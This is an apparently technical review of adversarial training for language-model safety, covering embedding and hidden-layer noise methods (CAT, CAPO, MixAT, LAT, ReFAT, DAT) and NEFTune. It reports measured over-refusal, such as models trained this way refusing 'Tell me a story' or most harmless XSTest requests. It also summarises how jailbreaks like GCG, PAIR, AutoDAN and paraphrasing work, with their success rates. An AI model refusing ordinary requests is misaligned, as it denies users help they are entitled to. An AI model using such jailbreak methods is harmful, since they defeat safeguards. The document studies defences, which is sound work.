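$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

where $x_u$ and $y_u$ are an ordinary request and its answer. Without the last term, a model could lower its loss by refusing everything.

The search targets one particular harmful reply, whereas FreeLB and similar methods raise the loss on the correct label. These objectives are equivalent when there are only two classes, but not for generated text, because a model can fail to produce the safe reply in many harmless ways.

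The second term has no lower limit, since the log-probability of the harmful reply can keep falling. In preliminary experiments this term tended to dominate training, and the resulting models stopped answering ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore flatten each of the first two terms almost completely once it falls below a cutoff. Their printed formula instead flattens the terms above the cutoff, which would hinder learning, but their appendix describes the version given here. The usual cutoffs were 0.5 for the safe reply and −5 for the harmful one. If the losses are averages per token, these correspond to typical token probabilities of 61% and 0.7%.

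A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. Let $h$ be the log-odds of the safe reply over the harmful one under attack, minus the same log-odds in the original model without an attack. CAPO minimises

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the target is $h = 2$, where the odds of the safe reply are about 7.4 times their original value. The loss rises again if $h$ exceeds 2, which discourages the model from drifting further from its original behaviour.

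### How much computation does it save?

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on real adversarial prompts. It finds them with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to append to a request. R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to update one example, about 128 times as many as the 20 that CAT and CAPO need.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report that CAPO's whole training run used 299 times less computation than R2D2's. This is partly because R2D2 processed 64,000 harmful examples and CAPO 23,000, so the figure of 128 better measures the savings from searching embeddings.

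Even ten steps may be more than necessary. With Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, GCG succeeded on 17.5% of the 40 test requests after ten-step CAPO training and on 7.5% after one-step training, a difference of only four requests. Training with the CAPO loss but no noise lowered GCG's success by one request, from 70% to 67.5%, so the gain comes from the noise.

### Results on five small models

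The table shows how often each attack obtained a harmful reply, in percent. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. "Harmless" is the share of 40 simple, harmless requests that the model answered. All five models date from 2023 or 2024.

| Model | Training | Harmless | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
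| Gemma 2B | None | 100 | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| | CAT | 100 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| | CAPO | 100 | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B | None | 97.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 40 |
| | CAT | 65 | 5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| | CAPO | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 100 | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| | CAT | 100 | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 100 | 75 | 60 | 87.5 |
| | CAT | 99 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| | R2D2 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
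| Llama 2 7B | None | 97.5 | 42.5 | 10 | 0 |
| | CAT | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Training on embedding noise reduced GCG's success on every model. It was less reliable against PAIR, which still succeeded on 77.5% of requests to Mistral after CAT training. Some tests recorded no successes in 40 attempts, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 7%.

The paper reports its Zephyr results inconsistently. The results table labels the CAT row "CAPO", although the text and training settings point to CAT. The text also gives PAIR's success against R2D2 as 40%. The 99% figure can't be exact either, since one refusal in 40 gives 97.5%.

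Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Conversation quality fell more. Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers out of ten, dropped from 7.28 to 5.51 after CAT.

The model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but complied with "Could you please tell me a story?", and polite phrasing also got it to comply with harmful requests. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse commands, whether or not they were harmful. Models trained with CAT did much better on harmless requests, except Phi-3-Mini, which refused 14 of the 40.

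### Why would embedding noise protect against real prompts?

The min-max formula does not guarantee protection against GCG or PAIR, because these attacks fall outside the region that the search covers. GCG adds tokens to the prompt, whereas the noise only moves the embeddings of existing tokens. The noise is also small, with a radius of 0.05 to 0.3 times the average length of an embedding. By comparison, two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 1.41 times that length apart. Any protection from these attacks therefore depends on the training generalising beyond that region.

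Xhonneux and colleagues offer some evidence that the method carries over to large language models. They found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation comes from only four models, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. When they removed the bound on the noise, the continuous attack broke every model. Anyone with a model's weights could use such an attack, because they can feed embeddings directly into the model.

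Fu and Wang (2026) gave the first theoretical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They analyse a simplified transformer that must predict $y$ for a new $x$, given a prompt of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a hidden linear rule. A trainable matrix $W$ turns each $x_i$ into an embedding $Wx_i$. Training adds worst-case noise of length up to $\epsilon$ to the embeddings, but the test attack changes some of the original $x_i$. They prove an upper bound on the error under this attack, and the bound falls as $\epsilon$ grows.

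We can see roughly why from the matrix. Changing an input by $d$ moves its embedding by $Wd$, and

$$\lVert Wd\rVert_2 \le \sigma_{\max}\lVert d\rVert_2$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $W$, the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. Noise of radius $\epsilon$ therefore covers every input change up to length $\epsilon/\sigma_{\max}$.

The bound is lowest when the singular values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore add to CAT a penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values. In tests with six language models and six attacks, they report a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and staying useful. The theorem covers linear regression with continuous inputs, so it suggests but doesn't prove a mechanism for language models.

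### Centring the noise on rephrased requests

*MixAT* (2025) addresses CAT's weakness against rewording by combining real text with embedding noise. For half of the training batches, it first replaces the harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase that uses one of 40 strategies, then runs CAT's search around the paraphrase. The other half uses noise around the plain request. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases, the combined examples come from

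$$\big\{E(x') + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\big\}$$

so there is one ball around each paraphrase instead of a single ball around the original.

The evaluation used 40 harmful requests and seven kinds of attack, including simply making the request directly. The "any attack" column gives the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, which is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. "Harmless" is the share of harmless requests that the model answered, out of the 250 in XSTest, a test for needless refusals. All numbers are percentages.

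| Model | Training | Paraphrase | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| | CAT | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| | Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| | MixAT | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| | CAT | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| | Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
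| | MixAT | 0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 57.5 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 100 | 99.2 |
| | CAT | 30.0 | 72.5 | 5.0 | 92.5 | 52.4 |
| | Paraphrases only | 10.0 | 50.0 | 67.5 | 85.0 | 71.6 |
| | MixAT | 0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 40.4 |

Training on noise and training on paraphrases protect against different attacks. CAT, which trains on noise, blocks most GCG attacks but lets many reworded requests through, while training on paraphrases alone does the opposite. With MixAT, which combines the two, at least one attack still succeeds on 15% to 25% of requests (for Zephyr, the table lists 15% but the text lists 12.5%). On the larger Qwen2.5 32B, the rate was 7.5% for MixAT and 82.5% for CAT.

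The released Zephyr CAT model also did worse in the retest than in the original paper, with PAIR succeeding on 42.5% of requests instead of 10%. The two evaluations used similar sets of requests, so the difference probably comes from how PAIR was run.

The MixAT paper describes its method as having the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but this depends on the model. Zephyr and Qwen2.5 32B answered more harmless requests after training with MixAT than with CAT, while the other two models answered fewer. Llama 3 refused 60% of harmless requests after MixAT training, up from 2%. Standard tests largely don't detect this problem. The same model's MMLU accuracy fell only from 60.8% to 59.1%, although its MT-Bench score, reported here on a 100-point scale, fell from 73.3 to 55.6.

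Users can reduce the refusals by scaling down the LoRA corrections that the method trains for the weight matrices. On Zephyr, multiplying these corrections by a factor between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of ability. A factor above 1 caused many more refusals.

Adding GCG prompts to a tenth of the training data lowered the "any attack" rate further, to 15% on Llama 3 and 5% on Qwen2.5 14B, but it increased Llama 3's training time on a single processor from 1 hour 40 minutes to almost 13 hours. On the same hardware, ordinary MixAT cost about $22 and CAT cost $32, because MixAT needed fewer training steps.

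### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds the noise after the model has processed the prompt through several layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, expected this to work better because deeper layers represent more abstract features. They perturbed the residual stream, the running set of vectors that each layer reads and adds to, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The noise has a separate norm limit at each layer and applies only to the prompt's positions. As in CAT, they searched for noise that pushes the model toward a specific harmful reply. An untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

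Sheshadri and colleagues added noise to both the embeddings and the hidden layers of Llama 3 8B during refusal training, and compared the result with refusal training without noise. The success rate of PAIR attacks fell from 14.3% to 3.3%, and that of GCG attacks from 3.9% to 0.9%. Accuracy on MMLU dropped from 63.9% to 61.3%. They didn't report a Llama 3 model trained with embedding noise alone, so these results don't show how much the hidden-layer noise adds. In their Llama 2 experiments, training with both kinds of noise took 9 times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as much.

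The rate of needless refusals depends heavily on the test. The Llama 3 model complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests that Sheshadri and colleagues had generated, but the released version answered only 63.6% of XSTest in the *MixAT* evaluation. At least one attack succeeded against that version on 40% of the harmful requests. The *MixAT* team could not reproduce this robustness when they retrained the model with the public code. The retrained model answered 84.4% of XSTest, but at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of the harmful requests.

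Other methods replace the search for hidden-layer noise with a simpler change. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes ReFAT, which removes a single direction associated with refusal from the model's hidden layers during training. Some GCG prompts still jailbroke the Llama 3 model trained this way. These prompts often looked very different from the harmless instructions used to compute the direction, so the paper proposes using more varied instructions.

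*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) criticises latent adversarial training (LAT) for making models less useful and for needing large sets of harmful prompts. It instead applies LAT to 66 harmless statements from personality psychology, and reports attack success rates near zero for direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak, with no loss on standard benchmarks. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) still uses LAT and ReFAT as baselines and includes needless refusals among its three main measures.

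### Requests that the training data leaves out

A model can refuse an elaborately optimised attack and still answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Adversarial training finds the worst point near each request in a fixed collection, but it does not protect against natural phrasings that are far from every request in that collection.

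Hu and colleagues' method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They give it a harmful reply, and it generates prompts that could have led to that reply. For each kind of harmful behaviour, they sample 1,000 prompts and keep the 16 that work best on the target model, then run CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts. Like FreeLB++, DAT sets no radius and limits the noise only by the number of steps. They report that DAT makes Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B much more robust than CAT, LAT and MixAT do.

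Two studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether embedding noise helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. *SecPO* (2026) tested six set-ups on Llama 3.1 8B, each with ten adjustable embeddings that represented the attacker's text. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed, real text, a baseline that left little room for improvement.

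*Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports the opposite result. Training on a stored collection of GCG attacks taught the model to block those attacks but not new ones, and GCG's success rate never fell below 28%. Searching for new embedding noise at every training step made GCG fail on most items, with a small loss of usefulness. The paper credits the idea of searching at every step to the AI model Claude Fable 5.1.

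The size of the noise may explain part of this success. Its radius was twice the average embedding length, at least six times the radius in CAT. If the limit applies to each token separately, a ball that large around an embedding of average length contains every other embedding of average length or less. The search region would then include most real replacements, which CAT's small balls almost certainly exclude.

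### NEFTune adds random noise for better answers

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses noise for a different purpose, instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to answer requests by training it on example instructions and answers. It adds random noise to the embeddings during this training and removes it afterwards. Because it needs no gradient search, it adds almost no computation.

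For a text of $L$ tokens with $d$ coordinates each, the noise is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,u, \qquad u_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-1, 1)$$

Jain and colleagues took this scaling from FreeLB's random start, so the noise on the whole text again has a typical length of $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$, regardless of $L$ and $d$. They used $\alpha = 5$, 10 or 15. In a sample of 5,200 training texts, noise of this size never moved a token's embedding closer to a different token's embedding than to its own original position.

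The main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The table shows the percentage of Llama 2 7B's answers that GPT-4 preferred after Llama was trained on each of four sets of instructions.

| Training data | Without noise | NEFTune |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8 | 64.7 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3 | 79.6 |
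| ShareGPT | 68.7 | 76.3 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0 | 70.6 |

People usually quote the 35-point gain on Alpaca, but the other gains are 8 to 9 points. The Alpaca gain fell to 14 points when ChatGPT was the judge. Jain and colleagues also chose the noise level by its score on AlpacaEval itself, which slightly favours NEFTune. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

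"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" suggests that the noise keeps the model from memorising the wording and length of the training answers. As evidence, it reports that the NEFTune model had a higher loss on its training data and a slightly lower loss on a different set of instructions. The paper states that this explanation is not conclusive.

### Do longer answers explain the gain?

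NEFTune's answers are much longer. With Alpaca, the average rose from 375 to 1,062 characters, and judges tend to prefer long answers. Jain and colleagues tested this by making an ordinary Llama 1 model write more:

| Llama 1 7B, trained on Alpaca | Preferred by GPT-4 (%) | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.4 | 375 |
| Must continue to a minimum length | 38.6 | 1,111 |
| Asked for a long and comprehensive answer | 48.0 | 621 |
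| NEFTune | 62.0 | 1,058 |

The NEFTune paper concludes that length alone can't account for the gain. But asking for longer answers recovered over half of the gain, even though those answers were still much shorter than NEFTune's. The model with a minimum length matched NEFTune's length, but a model that can't stop is likely to pad its answers. The experiment doesn't include a model that writes good answers of about 1,060 characters without noise, so length could explain more than half of the gain.

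Human readers also preferred NEFTune, though by less than GPT-4 did. The readers, who had written the NEFTune paper, compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They chose NEFTune in 88 cases and the ordinary model in 30, and called 22 a draw. Excluding draws, NEFTune won 74.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% when GPT-4 judged the same kind of comparison.

Later results are mixed. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers. Rewriting those answers and adding NEFTune raised the model's score on a newer version of AlpacaEval from 3.16% to 7.88%, with almost no change in the length of its answers. Scores can therefore rise without longer answers, but the rewriting also contributed to this gain. NEFTune added at most 0.32 points on other base models, and it had no consistent benefit on MT-Bench. *Instruction Tuning With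 Loss Over Instructions* (2024), however, found that NEFTune could further improve the paper's own training method.

NEFTune's benefit seems to depend on the amount of training data. In the *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024), human evaluators preferred the NEFTune version of a 7-billion-parameter model 55% of the time. This fell to 48%, erasing the advantage, when the developers trained on their full set of 4 million examples. This fits the explanation that the noise prevents overfitting, which is a bigger risk with little data.

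NEFTune's random noise also beat adversarial noise, the opposite of what Miyato and colleagues found. Jain and colleagues compared NEFTune with a tuned version of FreeLB on Llama 1 7B. With ChatGPT as the judge, the AlpacaEval scores were 62.3% without noise, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with NEFTune. But AlpacaEval rewards style and length as well as correctness, so this doesn't show that random noise would also be better for classification.

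The method spread quickly because it takes only a few lines of code. According to *Baichuan2-Sum* (2024), Hugging Face had built it into TRL, a widely used training library, by January 2024. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) applies it to recognising names and amounts in financial texts, with noise of fixed magnitude 0.1. If that is the range for each coordinate, the noise is much larger than under Jain's original rule, which with $\alpha = 5$ gives a range of about 0.011 for a sentence of 50 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each.
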